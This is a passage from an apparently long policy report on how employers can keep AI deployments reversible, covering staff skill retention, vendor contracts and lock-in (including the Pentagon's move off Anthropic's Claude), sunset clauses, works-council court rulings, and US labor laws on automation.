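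An insurer already knows how its closed claims ended, so it can use them as a cheap simulator. Staff can rehearse their response to a hurricane or work through unusual claims they have not prepared for. The argument for such drills in offices rests mainly on the analogy with aviation.

### Sessions without AI, and rotation

Regular sessions without AI are easier to arrange. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) recommends alternating assisted and unassisted work, and *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* recommends that doctors set aside time to practice without AI. The head of the software company htmx has banned AI coding assistants one day a week and promotes the idea on the website No AI Fridays. None of the three tested whether such sessions preserve skill. The closest evidence comes from the colonoscopy studies, which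 conflict. Doctors in Yokohama and Poland did about half their work without AI, but unaided detection fell only in Poland.

The skill equations from Lambiotte give a rough idea of how much practice people need. If someone spends a share f of their time working alone and switches often, their skill settles at

fλ_H / [fλ_H + (1 − f)λ_A],

where λ_H is the rate of relearning and λ_A the rate of erosion. One day in five keeps skill at 0.8 only if people relearn 16 times as fast as they forget. If they work alone half the time, relearning has to be only four times as fast. A weekly session may therefore be enough for a skill that fades over years, but not for one that fades over weeks.

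An insurer that does half its work by hand can either give that work to a permanent team or rotate everyone through it. With a permanent team, half the staff stay at full skill and the rest eventually lose theirs, so average skill is 0.5, where 1 is full skill. Rotation raises the average to 0.67 if people relearn twice as fast as they forget, but lowers it to 0.33 if they forget twice as fast as they relearn. Rotation therefore suits experienced staff whose skill returns quickly. These figures are only calculations from the model, but either arrangement keeps the manual procedures and software in use.

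### Judging before the AI does

Some employers ask staff to think before they consult AI. Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem first, according to Singh and colleagues. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) suggests that prompting people to think early in a task may keep them more engaged.

Having people judge before they see the AI's answer protects decisions better than it builds skill. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) cites research in which people who judged first relied less on wrong AI answers. But it also describes three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina on judging the nutrients in meals. People who decided first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation learned no more than people who were simply told whether they were right. Participants did learn when the AI gave an explanation without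 a recommendation.

These results support the common objection that reviewers should not be counted as a reserve, because checking an AI's output is not practice. Trattner distinguishes tasks that people can complete by copying the AI from tasks that require them to apply the rule themselves. An adjuster can approve a settlement without reading the file, but has to work out what the policy covers to say which of four changes to the facts would alter the settlement. Trattner's theory is so far untested, but it exposes a weakness in the model by Singh and colleagues, which treats deeper review and hands-on work as the same kind of engagement.

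An insurer could hide the AI's answer on a random tenth of claims, have an adjuster settle each one, and then compare the adjuster's decision with the AI's. This would give adjusters practice and regularly measure their unaided skill. The capacity calculation should count reviewers only at the level they reach on those claims.

### Training replacements

At the 6% annual rate at which claims adjusters leave, the insurer will lose three or four of the 56 people each year. If training takes four years, the insurer needs about 13 juniors in training at any time to replace them.

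Hiring juniors is not enough if AI does the work they would learn from, a problem that *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* calls "never-skilling". Juniors need cases reserved for them to handle without AI, and some hospitals and employers require a minimum number of these before allowing them to use it.

AI can still help train people. In a cancer-diagnosis experiment, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people who trained with AI and then worked without it were 3.2 percentage points more accurate than people who never had it (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 6.3). *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) tested driving assistance designed to teach, with 60 learners in a simulator. Learners who used it improved their unaided skill up to seven times as much as those with standard assistance, and had half as many collisions as those who practised alone. Both experiments measured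 learning on narrow tasks, and an experienced adjuster has to learn much more than that.

### Paying for people the AI could replace

The 56 people in the example would be working, although critics of reserves see them as an idle cost. If 35 of them are needed for complex claims anyway, the reserve is the other 21, who also settle claims. At $100,000 each, those 21 cost $2.1 million a year, minus the value of what they produce.

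Having staff practice without AI can cost less than keeping extra staff. If practice raises retained skill from 0.8 to 0.9, the insurer must keep 46 people instead of 56. If those 46 work without AI one day a week, at half their usual speed, the insurer loses the output of 4.6 people and saves ten salaries. This works only for skills that fade slowly enough to be maintained by one day of practice a week.

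The critics are right about skills that nobody will need or that people keep without special effort. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of skill loss after exposure to AI in only one study, the Polish one. An employer should therefore test its own staff before paying for years of practice. It should also release the reserve once it has measured the labor effects and decided to keep the AI.

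A harder objection is that people may do the work worse than the AI. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* notes a growing number of studies in which AI, alone or together with a clinician, outperforms clinicians working alone. In *Tool and Trainer?*, access to AI during the task raised accuracy by 7.7 points. Practising without AI on live cases would then harm some patients or customers now, to prepare for a reversal that may never happen. Where mistakes are serious, staff should practise on past cases or in simulators.

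The objection also limits what a reversal can achieve. If no adjuster can match the accuracy the insurer has promised its customers, keeping more adjusters will not help. The insurer can either lower the standard or have adjusters decide claims and use the AI to check their decisions. The second option returns the work to people but leaves the insurer dependent on its AI supplier. An insurer that reverts because of lost jobs might reasonably accept slower settlements, but wrongly refusing more claims would be harder to justify, because customers would lose money they were owed in order to protect the jobs.

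## Buying AI so that it can be given up

An insurer that keeps enough practised adjusters may still be unable to return the work to them if its contract commits it to years of AI fees or if only the vendor's software can read the claim files. The insurer can prevent much of this problem when it buys the system, while vendors are still competing for the order.

### How quickly organisations come to depend on a vendor

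Dependence on an AI vendor grows through ordinary use. Staff write prompts that suit one model, programmers connect it to other software, and records accumulate in the vendor's format. The US government's break with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives some idea of how long it takes to undo such dependence.

At the end of February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reports that most agencies had to stop immediately, but the Pentagon got six months because military platforms already relied on the technology. Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* (2026) reports that within days the Departments of State, Treasury, and Health and Human Services said they had stopped.

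The Pentagon needed more than seven months to stop using Anthropic's AI. In mid-March its chief AI officer expected it to take over a month just to start replacing the tools then used in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the official in charge of the department's technology, said the move was about 90% complete (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026), from the Spanish news site Qué!, reports that the removal came more than a month after the deadline. The department couldn't wait for the courts to settle the dispute, because an appeals court upheld the blacklisting only in late September (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

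Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that technicians can install a different model within minutes, but then have to remove each connection to other software separately and get the replacement through security reviews. Users also have to learn the new model's mistakes, and Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that they would keep checking for Claude's errors instead. Anthropic received clearance for classified work only in late 2024, so the Pentagon became this dependent on Claude in little more than a year.

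The change may have done little harm. Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, whose military software had included Claude, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Michael said that some users preferred the new models. Both men had reasons to describe the move as a success, and neither gave performance figures. Michael also said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whichever company had made it.

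Few organisations face such an order, and those that can choose usually stay with their provider. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) found that less than 1% of cloud customers, who rent processing and storage from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, change provider each year. The obstacles include incompatible features, staff whose skills apply to only one provider's system, and egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out.

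The 1% figure does not measure lock-in directly, since some customers stay because they are satisfied. It also covers cloud services in general. An office that uses a chatbot to draft letters stores little with the vendor and might leave in days, as the State Department did. A voice agent that opens claims, looks up policies and writes to the payment system is closer to the Pentagon's case.

Introductory prices can speed up the loss of staff. Will (2026) reports in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* that federal agencies could get Claude for $1 per user until the end of October. An agency that plans its staffing around such a price may have lost people by the time the offer ends, as in Lambiotte's model of a temporary price cut.

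### Changing vendor and returning to human work

The Pentagon's seven months cover a switch from one AI system to others, so they are not an estimate of how long a return to human planning would take. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. At 40 hours a week each, the older method took 4,000 hours of work. By these figures, returning to human planning would require all 50 planners, while another AI vendor could take over the task without them.

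A buyer that wants to return to human work also needs software that people can use, such as the offline copy that helped the Finnish accountants recover. Renewing the licence for the old claims system, or at least keeping the right to read its files, may therefore be worthwhile until the insurer has measured the labor effects.

Many organisations would also turn to outside suppliers of human work, such as call centres and translation agencies. These suppliers can disappear even if the buyer does everything right, because their survival depends on all their customers. A call centre that loses its largest client has little reason to keep the staff who served that client beyond their notice period. In a survey published in 2024 by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36% of translators said they had lost work to generative AI. Members chose whether to answer, so the true share may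 be lower. Nobody has measured how fast agencies could rebuild.

An agreement like Deutsche Telekom's, which protects employees by cutting subcontracting first, keeps skills inside the company but makes this outside reserve shrink faster. An insurer can preserve some of that capacity by continuing to buy it. If a person costs $5 more per call than the AI, sending 100,000 calls a year to an outside centre adds $500,000 to the insurer's annual costs. The contract should state how many more calls the centre must be able to take and how quickly, because a supplier that has promised the same spare staff to five insurers can't serve them all if they stop using AI at the same time.

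### Term, payment and volume

Suppose the insurer in the earlier example pays its AI vendor $5 million a year under a five-year contract, and learns after two years whether the system does more harm than good. If it then reverts but still owes the remaining $15 million, the cost of reversal rises from $20 million to $35 million. With a 30% chance that the system does more harm than good, this lowers the value of the option to revert from $22 million to $17.5 million.

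A short initial term avoids that loss, but vendors usually charge more for one. If the price is $6 million a year for the first two years and $5 million a year for a three-year renewal, the insurer pays $2 million extra to avoid an expected loss of $4.5 million. The shorter term would be worthwhile at any premium below 45%. An even shorter term can be a worse deal. If the insurer renewed every year and paid $6 million each time, the expected extra cost would be $4.1 million, almost as much as the expected loss it avoids. The first term should therefore last until the insurer expects to have measured the effects and decided, plus some margin for delay.

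Paying in stages limits what the insurer owes if it stops halfway. With 80 teams in four groups, it would pay for each group only after deciding to extend the system to that group. The insurer loses some of the discount for a large order, and the vendor may ask for a separate set-up fee. Payments should depend on work completed to the agreed standard. A fee based on salaries saved would give the vendor a reason to press for staff cuts before anyone knows whether the system can replace those people.

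A minimum volume has a similar effect on staffing. If the insurer must send 90% of its claims through the AI, it can't leave a quarter of its teams without the system as a comparison group. If it reversed the deployment, it would still have to pay for claims the AI no longer handled. Without a minimum, the price per claim will probably be higher. If the vendor insists on a minimum, the insurer can set it at the volume of the teams already using the system and suspend it during drills and reversals.

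The *Cloud services market study final report*, published in 2023 by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, warned that discounts for committing to a minimum spend in cloud contracts lower customers' costs but can encourage them to use one provider for nearly everything. Two years later, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that such agreements did not harm competition, because rival providers could profitably match them. This is less reassuring for an employer that wants to go back to human work, because a rival vendor may compensate a new customer for a lost discount, but no vendor will do so for a customer that plans to buy less AI.

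### Data, model changes and continued access

To return a claim to an adjuster, the insurer needs the customer's documents, a record of what the AI decided and why, and any corrections staff made, all in a form that people can read and the manual software can open. A copy of the vendor's search index would help another AI system far more than an adjuster. The contract should also cover usage logs, since an employer can't link changes in hiring to the AI without knowing which tasks the AI did in each team. The insurer pays for storage and for protecting a second copy of its customers' personal data.

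The buyer should also be told before the vendor changes the model. Staff who checked one version's work may miss the next version's errors, and a change halfway through a trial makes its results harder to interpret. A draft contract clause from the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, would require 30 days' notice before a contractor replaced a model, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It would require seven days' notice for changes that make performance noticeably worse. An earlier draft would have given agencies access to the old and new versions side by side for 30 days after a major change and 15 days after a minor one, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

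Thirty days may be too short to find out whether a new model is worse. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 6% takes about 8,150 claims for each version, according to the formula used earlier for departures. An office with 100 new claims a day would need 81 days to collect that many, even if both versions processed every claim. The office can start sooner by testing both versions on closed claims with known outcomes. The buyer pays for this testing and gets improvements later, and the vendor has to run two versions at once.

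Continued access during an exit gives people time to relearn the work, which took up to 11.5 weeks in the earlier example. An insurer that chooses when to leave can retrain its staff before it gives notice, but if the vendor ends the service, the insurer has only the time its contract guarantees. The clause should therefore also apply when the vendor withdraws the product or refuses to renew. Six months of access would cost $2.5 million in fees at the earlier price, on top of the salaries of the people taking over. No contract can guarantee access if the vendor goes bankrupt or a government bans the product.

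### Exit plans, reporting and the right to stop

An exit plan names the people who would take over the work, the software they would use, and the order in which work would return to them. The drill described in the previous section would test the plan properly, while a test that only moves data to another provider would leave most of it unexamined. If a drill slows a team of 20 people, each paid $100,000 a year, to half speed for two weeks, the insurer loses about $38,000 worth of their time. The contract should let the insurer switch the AI off for drills without a penalty and require the vendor to help with the first one.

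Both the vendor and the employer have to report labor effects. The vendor can count the tasks that the AI completed alone and those it passed to a person, while the employer has the figures on vacancies, hiring, hours and pay. Contractors must report too, because if the AI takes over calls that a contractor used to handle, the jobs disappear from the contractor's payroll and the employer's own figures don't change. Contractors may charge for the reports and may object to disclosing staffing figures that rivals could use.

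The insurer also needs the right to end the contract when a labor trigger reaches its limit. An ordinary right to terminate for breach won't help, because an AI system can meet every performance standard while junior hiring falls sharply. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the revised GSA draft gives contractors written notice and a chance to fix a problem before a termination for cause. That process suits a security failure, but a vendor cannot fix an employer's decision to leave posts empty.

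Vendors can fairly object to this right because the employer controls the indicator. An insurer that found a cheaper supplier could leave seven posts unfilled and end the contract. The parties can prevent this with a break fee that covers the vendor's unrecovered set-up costs and falls to zero over the first term. They can also bar the insurer from giving the same work to another AI vendor for a year after such an exit. The fee makes reversal more expensive, but the insurer knows the amount in advance.

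### What existing rules require

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memo known as M-25-22, sets rules for US federal agencies' AI contracts. It applies to contracts solicited or extended since 30 September 2025, and an OECD entry from July 2026, *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026), still lists it. Contracts must protect against lock-in, with terms such as data portability, knowledge transfer and clear pricing. The memo suggests that agencies favour vendors without minimum spending requirements and encourages them to require a return to the previous version if a new one falls short. It does not cover national security systems, which make up much of the Pentagon's AI use.

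Two of the memo's provisions could, with small changes, support a return to human work. Agencies must be able to evaluate a system regularly on test data that the vendor can't see. They could give the same cases to staff working without AI to learn whether people still meet the standard. Agencies should also, where practicable, set criteria for ending the use of a system, such as changes in cost, agency needs, vendor requirements and model performance. An agency could add labor effects to that list. The memo's detailed exit steps begin only once an agency has decided not to extend a contract, which is too late to start training people.

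The GSA clause would add more specific duties, but it is still a proposal. GSA published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March and a narrower version in June, which it offered for comment before any further action (GSA, 2026).

The European Union has model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI. A group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission revised them in March 2025, with one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses cover documentation, human oversight, audits and the handover of data sets. They are voluntary and leave payment, delivery and liability to the rest of the contract, so a public employer would itself have to write most of the terms discussed above.

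The EU's Data Act goes further because it binds cloud providers regardless of their contracts. Since September 2025, providers have been able to demand at most two months' notice from a customer that wants to leave. They must then normally complete the switch within 30 days while keeping the service running, or within seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible. Customers may move to another provider or to their own equipment. Switching fees end on 12 January 2027. Until then, providers may charge only what the switch costs them, which is what IBM told the British investigators it planned to do (CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*). The Act will often cover AI services that run in the cloud, but it does not forbid penalties for leaving a fixed-term contract early, so a short first term still matters.

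Britain has chosen a lighter approach. The CMA's inquiry group recommended an investigation that could have led to binding rules for Microsoft and Amazon. According to Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*, the authority instead accepted promises from both companies on egress fees and compatibility, and will review them after six months.

The strictest exit duties apply to finance. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks, insurers and other financial firms need exit plans for technology services that support critical or important functions. These plans must be documented, sufficiently tested and periodically reviewed, and must let the firm move the service to another provider or bring it in-house without disrupting its business. Contracts must include a transition period during which the supplier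 keeps providing the service. A European insurer whose AI handles claims would probably have to comply, but its exit plan could be to run a different model on its own servers.

| Rule | Status | Help with changing vendor | Help with returning to human work | What it covers about workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memo M-25-22 | In force, except for national security systems | Portability, knowledge transfer, clear pricing | None directly | Feedback from users of the system |
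| GSA draft clause | Proposal, revised in June 2026 | Data portability, notice of model changes | None directly | Nothing on jobs |
| EU model clauses | Voluntary, revised in March 2025 | Documentation, handover of data sets | Little | The people who oversee the AI |
| EU Data Act | In application since September 2025 | Short notice, continued service, no switching fees from 2027 | Data can return to the customer | Nothing |
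| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | In application since January 2025 | Tested exit plan, transition period | Allows a return in-house, but not necessarily to people | Staff training in digital resilience |

None of the five requires a buyer to measure effects on employment or to keep people able to do the work. They are meant to protect competition, data and continuity of service, and a second AI vendor is usually enough for that. An employer that wants more has to negotiate it or accept it in an agreement with its workers.

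### Vendors' objections and the replies

Companies that sell to the US government have objected to the GSA draft. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argues that the terms depart from normal commercial practice and could discourage contractors from using AI. Most of the coalition's members build on another company's model, so they can't make the developer disclose how the model works or change the developer's standard terms. The coalition wants contractors excused when the developer refuses to cooperate. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, asks for a phased timetable and calls some duties unworkable for developers who publish their models for anyone to download.

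A reseller doesn't control the model, so it can't promise 30 days' notice of a change if the developer gives it only ten. But excusing the reseller leaves the risk with the buyer, who knows even less about the developer's plans. It would be better for the reseller to disclose, before the buyer signs, how much notice the developer has promised. The buyer can then choose a different product, or one that runs on a model whose weights the buyer holds, so that nobody else can withdraw it.

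Vendors also worry about their intellectual property. The draft gives the government ownership of everything the model produces under a contract, including logs, even where the output draws on the contractor's own material. The coalition warns that this could transfer its members' methods to the government without payment. It wants contractors to keep usage metrics and platform records that contain no government data. An employer can largely accept this, because it needs a permanent right to copy and use the records, not ownership. It should still insist on counts of completed tasks for each team, since it can't measure labor effects without them.

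Price is the harder issue because a vendor that may lose a customer after two years will charge more or invest less in adapting its product. Suppose the insurer pays $5 million a year for a service that costs the vendor $3 million a year to provide. If there is a 30% chance that the insurer leaves three years early, the vendor expects to lose $1.8 million in profit, and the insurer expects to save $4.5 million in fees. An extra $0.9 million in each of the first two years would cover the vendor's expected loss. Both can gain because, if the insurer leaves, the vendor no longer has to spend money on a service the insurer doesn't want.

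The gain shrinks when most of the vendor's spending comes at the start. If running the service costs only $1 million a year and the rest of the fee repays earlier investment, the vendor expects to lose $3.6 million and needs 36% more in the first two years. The parties can make this cost visible by pricing the set-up work separately. Vendors may ask for even more, because customers who insist on an exit right are probably the most likely to use it.

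CMA's *Appendix K Public sector procurement* records Oracle's point that the law may not allow some government agencies to accept a short-term loss on switching, even if they would save money later. Such an agency should include the cost of leaving the AI system in its original budget request, when it compares the system with the staff who do the work now. Small firms rarely have the bargaining power to obtain these terms alone, but they could buy through a trade association that negotiates one contract for all its members.

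## Expiry dates, consultation and agreements that can stop a deployment

An insurer may keep a harmful AI system even when it has practised staff and a contract it can leave, because the system keeps running unless someone decides to stop it. A sunset clause reverses this default by ending the deployment on a set date unless someone makes the case for renewing it. Consultation rights, collective agreements and dismissal law can give workers a similar check, although several of these only postpone job losses.

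### What a sunset clause has to settle

An expiry date shifts the burden of proof from the people who think a system is doing harm to the people who want to keep it. This shift matters most when the evidence is weak, as it often will be for effects on hiring and departures.

The expiry date has to fall after the evidence arrives and before reverting becomes impractical. No date works for the claims office in the first section, because reverting becomes impractical nine months before the office can decide. If it keeps enough people practised in the old process to extend that limit to twenty months, it can set the expiry date at the end of month nineteen, when it expects to decide.

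The clause should also name the evidence the board needs: labor indicators for teams with and without the AI, and the result of a recent drill with the system off, which shows whether the deployment can still be allowed to expire. Managers whose budgets depend on the savings can supply figures but shouldn't vote.

On expiry, the office can't switch the system off immediately, because it may need up to six months to return the work to people. The clause must therefore let the AI keep running for a limited time while people take over, and it must stop managers from removing posts before the decision.

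Automatic expiry can be expensive if the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the insurer in the earlier worked example reaches the date after two years and has learned nothing, so it still sees a 30% chance that the system does more harm than good. In millions of dollars, keeping the system for the remaining eight years is worth 0.7 × 80 − 0.3 × 120 = 20, while reverting costs 20. If p is the probability of harm, expiry is better than permanent renewal only when

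80 − 200p < −20,

or when p is above 50%. But a one-year renewal that settles the question is worth more than either. On average it brings in 2.5 during the year and costs 4 in readiness. The insurer then gains 70 in the good case or pays 20 to revert in the bad one, for an expected total of 41.5. A clause should therefore allow a short renewal when the evidence is unclear, and limit how often the board can use it.

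### Whether expiry dates lead to real reviews

Most experience with sunset clauses comes from legislation, and it is mixed. When the US Congress passed the PATRIOT Act in 2001, it set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. The expiry date forced a debate, but in 2006 Congress made 14 of the provisions permanent, so they no longer had an expiry date to force another. It extended the other two several times, until they lapsed in 2020.

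Since 1977, Texas has given most of its state agencies expiry dates, usually twelve years apart. A commission with its own permanent staff investigates each agency before its date, and the legislature has abolished dozens and reorganised others. The staff are probably important, because they produce an assessment that the agency didn't write.

Even in Texas, an expiry date is a weak threat to something people can't do without. In 2017 the legislature ended its regular session without renewing five agencies, including the board that licenses doctors, and renewed them only after the governor called a special session. Nobody seriously proposed leaving the state unable to license doctors, so the deadline mainly gave politicians something to bargain with.

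These cases don't show a rate of routine renewal for workplace AI. A high rate would be hard to interpret, because many of the renewed programmes may have deserved renewal.

### An expiry date after the staff have left

An employer that has let its staff go is in the same position as the Texas legislature. In the 100-person department described earlier, the insurer has to restore 60 units of output within eight weeks. If 30 people remain on the expiry date, it can reach only 48.5 units, even if it asks all 70 former employees to return. The board will renew the deployment regardless of the evidence about jobs, because letting it expire would leave claims unpaid.

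An expiry date is therefore useful only if the employer must also remain able to revert throughout the deployment. A clause for the claims office could read as follows.

> The company may use the AI claims agent from 1 January 2027 until 31 July 2028. During that time it will keep at least 63 people who can settle claims without the agent. Every six months it will test this by switching the agent off for one team for two weeks. If a test fails, no further team gets the agent until the company has hired or retrained enough people to pass. By 30 June 2028 the chief risk officer will report to the board and to employee representatives on vacancies, junior hires, hours, pay, departures and unaided skill, comparing teams with and without the agent. If the report is late, the permission ends on 31 July. The board may renew the permission only by a vote, with written reasons, after hearing the employee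 representatives. If the evidence is inconclusive, it may renew once, for up to twelve months. If it does not renew, people will take back the work within six months. During those months the company may use the agent only for claims that people cannot yet handle, and it will not cut any claims posts.

The figure of 63 comes from the earlier calculation for a 100-person department, so other employers would have to calculate their own. The tests matter most if the board renews, because the office would pass its twenty-month limit during the extra year unless it had stopped losing capacity.

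A company that writes this clause for itself can delete it. The clause is binding only if someone else, such as a union, a works council or a regulator, can enforce it.

### French courts and the "pilot" defence

French companies with at least fifty employees must consult their works council, an elected body representing the staff, before introducing new technologies. The law firm Ogletree Deakins explains that the council's opinion isn't binding, so an employer can go ahead after a negative one. But if the employer starts without waiting for the opinion, a court can suspend the project.

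The court in Nanterre, near Paris, first did this to an AI project on 14 February 2025. The company had presented several AI tools to its council in January 2024 and maintained it only had to inform the council. The council sued in June, and the company opened a consultation in September, according to *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA*, an article from another law firm, CMS. In November the council went back to court because staff were already using the tools.

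The company replied that it was only testing the tools. The court called this a first implementation, because everyone who reported to the chief operating officer had access to one program, Finovox, and the company had trained its whole communications department in another, Synthesia. The court suspended the tools until the consultation ended, with a penalty of €1,000 a day for each violation, and awarded the council €5,000 in damages, half of what the council had asked for.

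The ruling came less than three months after the November request but thirteen months after the company had presented the project. If a claims office had begun using the AI when it announced the project and reached its limit after ten months, it might have been unable to reverse the deployment by the time of the ruling.

Other courts have since ruled on similar disputes.

| Court and date | What the employer was doing | Outcome |
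|---|---|---|
| Nanterre, 14 February 2025 | Letting whole departments use AI tools during a "pilot" | Suspended until the consultation ends |
| Créteil, 15 July 2025 | Introducing generative AI at a press group | Suspended until the consultation ends |
| Paris, 2 September 2025 | Extending an AI platform at the broadcaster France Télévisions from about 800 employees to everyone | Suspended for consultation |
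| Paris, same ruling | Updating a personnel chatbot already in use for three years | No new consultation |
| Nanterre, 29 January 2026 | Replacing one AI-assisted skills tool with two others | Consultation required |
| Paris, 10 February 2026 | Testing Microsoft's Copilot 365 with volunteers for four months | No consultation required |

The Créteil judge needed little evidence about the particular tools, because it was enough that AI is a new technology and that its use in the press is likely to affect the working conditions of journalists and other employees. The second Nanterre ruling, as CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA* recounts, went further by ordering consultation even though the judge accepted that the old software already used AI and that the new tools did little more. The judge based the order on the effects of the change, since the company was extending the new tools from two business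 units to all staff and would use their data in annual reviews.

The Copilot case concerned a narrower legal question, whether the tool was a major change to health, safety or working conditions. The council had appointed an expert on the ground that it was. According to CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important*, the Paris court cancelled the appointment for two reasons, either of which would have been enough: the tool was in a short, voluntary test, and its effect on working conditions was very limited because it wasn't aimed at particular tasks or jobs. The court dismissed the council's warnings about lost jobs and skills as hypothetical.

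These are all urgent-procedure rulings by first-instance courts, so higher courts may yet draw the line elsewhere.

### What makes a pilot real in law

The rulings suggest that whether a project is a test or a deployment depends little on what the employer calls it and more on how it is run. A pilot lasts for a limited time, and the employer has not yet decided whether to continue. It involves a limited group, preferably volunteers, and its results don't affect pay, appraisals or how work is organised. If the test continues until the deployment is effectively settled, CMS accepts that the council can demand consultation.

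A pilot that meets this test may be too short, and too dependent on volunteers, to measure labor effects. The trial recommended earlier would give AI to 40 randomly chosen teams for a year, and a French judge could easily treat that as a first implementation. The employer's best course is to consult the council before the trial starts, so that the council can ask for a baseline, a comparison group and an end date while the employer can still provide them. CMS notes that some recent collective agreements already require employers to inform the council before a trial.

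The Copilot ruling also leaves councils with a problem of proof, because they can only hypothesise about job losses before a deployment, and by the time they have data the staff may have gone. In CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*, Grégoire Loiseau, a law professor who works with the firm, argues that a council need not show actual harm but must identify a specific, foreseeable risk. He criticises the France Télévisions ruling because the court ordered consultation while acknowledging that the platform's impact was not precisely known. In his view, the council had had time to find out, since about 800 employees had used the platform for months.

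Loiseau also points out that consulting people after a project has begun is useful only if the company can still change it. An office move is hard to undo. A company can stop using an AI tool, so a late consultation can still influence the outcome, but only while the staff and procedures remain. If the company has closed the manual process, suspending the tool stops the service without bringing back the manual work.

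### German works councils

German works councils can block some deployments. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Courts read this requirement broadly, and much office software falls under it because it records what users do. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision.

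This power has limits. In January 2024 the Hamburg labor court refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer couldn't see the usage data. The power also doesn't let the council veto job cuts. When a company makes a major change to its operations, the council can negotiate over it and force the company to agree a social plan that compensates the affected workers, but it can't prevent the change.

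A council can still use its consent to bargain for a trial period, a comparison group or regular practice without the AI. But German law normally keeps the terms of an expired works agreement on these subjects in force until the parties replace them, so permission for a six-month AI trial could remain in force in month seven. To prevent this, the parties have to write into the agreement that the permission ends on the expiry date and that no term continues after it.

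### Agreements that limit automation

Unions can negotiate limits on automation that apply for years. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts ratified a six-year contract in February 2025, after a three-day strike the previous October. It bars port employers from using equipment that works without human involvement until the contract ends on 30 September 2030. Employers can introduce other new technology after agreeing with the union on staffing.

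The ban's effect on jobs is hard to isolate because the previous contract already banned full automation, so comparing the ports before and after 2025 would reveal little. The ban keeps people working in the terminals, which preserves their skills and the procedures they use. But the wage increase raises the savings employers can expect from automating once the ban ends.

The 2023 UPS contract has a similar end date, in 2028. When either agreement expires, workers lose its protection, but the employer could keep using the technology without renewed permission. A union that wants the employer to bear the burden of proof has to negotiate a different term, under which permission for each automated system expires on a set date.

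### California's SB 951

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 951 on 30 September 2026, a month after the legislature passed it. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), is much weaker than the version its sponsors introduced.

California already required employers to give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more people within 30 days at a site that employs at least 75. If AI or other automation caused the layoffs wholly or in substantial part, SB 951 requires the employer to include in that notice the number and location of the affected jobs, the job functions it will automate, and the type of system it is using. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* confirms that the coverage thresholds, notice period and penalties stay the same, so SB 951 doesn't delay layoffs any further.

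The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) show that several stronger provisions were dropped. The notice period was originally 90 days, and the threshold was 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce. Displaced workers at larger employers would have had the first chance to bid for other jobs there. Employers would also have had to notify the state when AI led them to permanently stop hiring for an occupation, or face a fine of up to $500 a day.

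The right to bid for other jobs was the provision most relevant to reversibility, because it could have kept experienced people inside the company. In *Is California reimagining WARN for the AI era?*, the lawyer Burns (2026) describes how employers shrink a workforce through attrition and reduced hiring without reaching the layoff threshold. The hiring notice would have covered that gap. Legislators replaced the notice with a single state report on AI and hiring, due by 1 January 2028. The section requiring the report is repealed a year later.

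Another law, AB 1609, may do more to keep people available. Newsom signed it earlier in September, and it requires businesses to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request (California Federation of Labor Unions, 2026). A company that has to meet this deadline needs trained people on duty, though perhaps far fewer than it would need for a full reversal.

### New York's limits on replacing public employees

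New York's LOADinG Act bars public employers from using an AI system in a way that displaces employees or transfers their existing duties to it. State agency staff have been protected since July 2025, according to the union CSEA's *Protecting Local Government Employees from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Later amendments added school districts, public universities, counties, cities, towns and villages.

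The Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*, a critical study from a conservative think tank, traces how the law changed. Legislators introduced it in 2023 to make government AI more accountable, and added the job protections three days before they passed it in June 2024. They twice repealed its requirements for impact assessments and human review before either took effect. They also removed a ban on giving AI any future duties that employees would ordinarily perform, again before it took effect.

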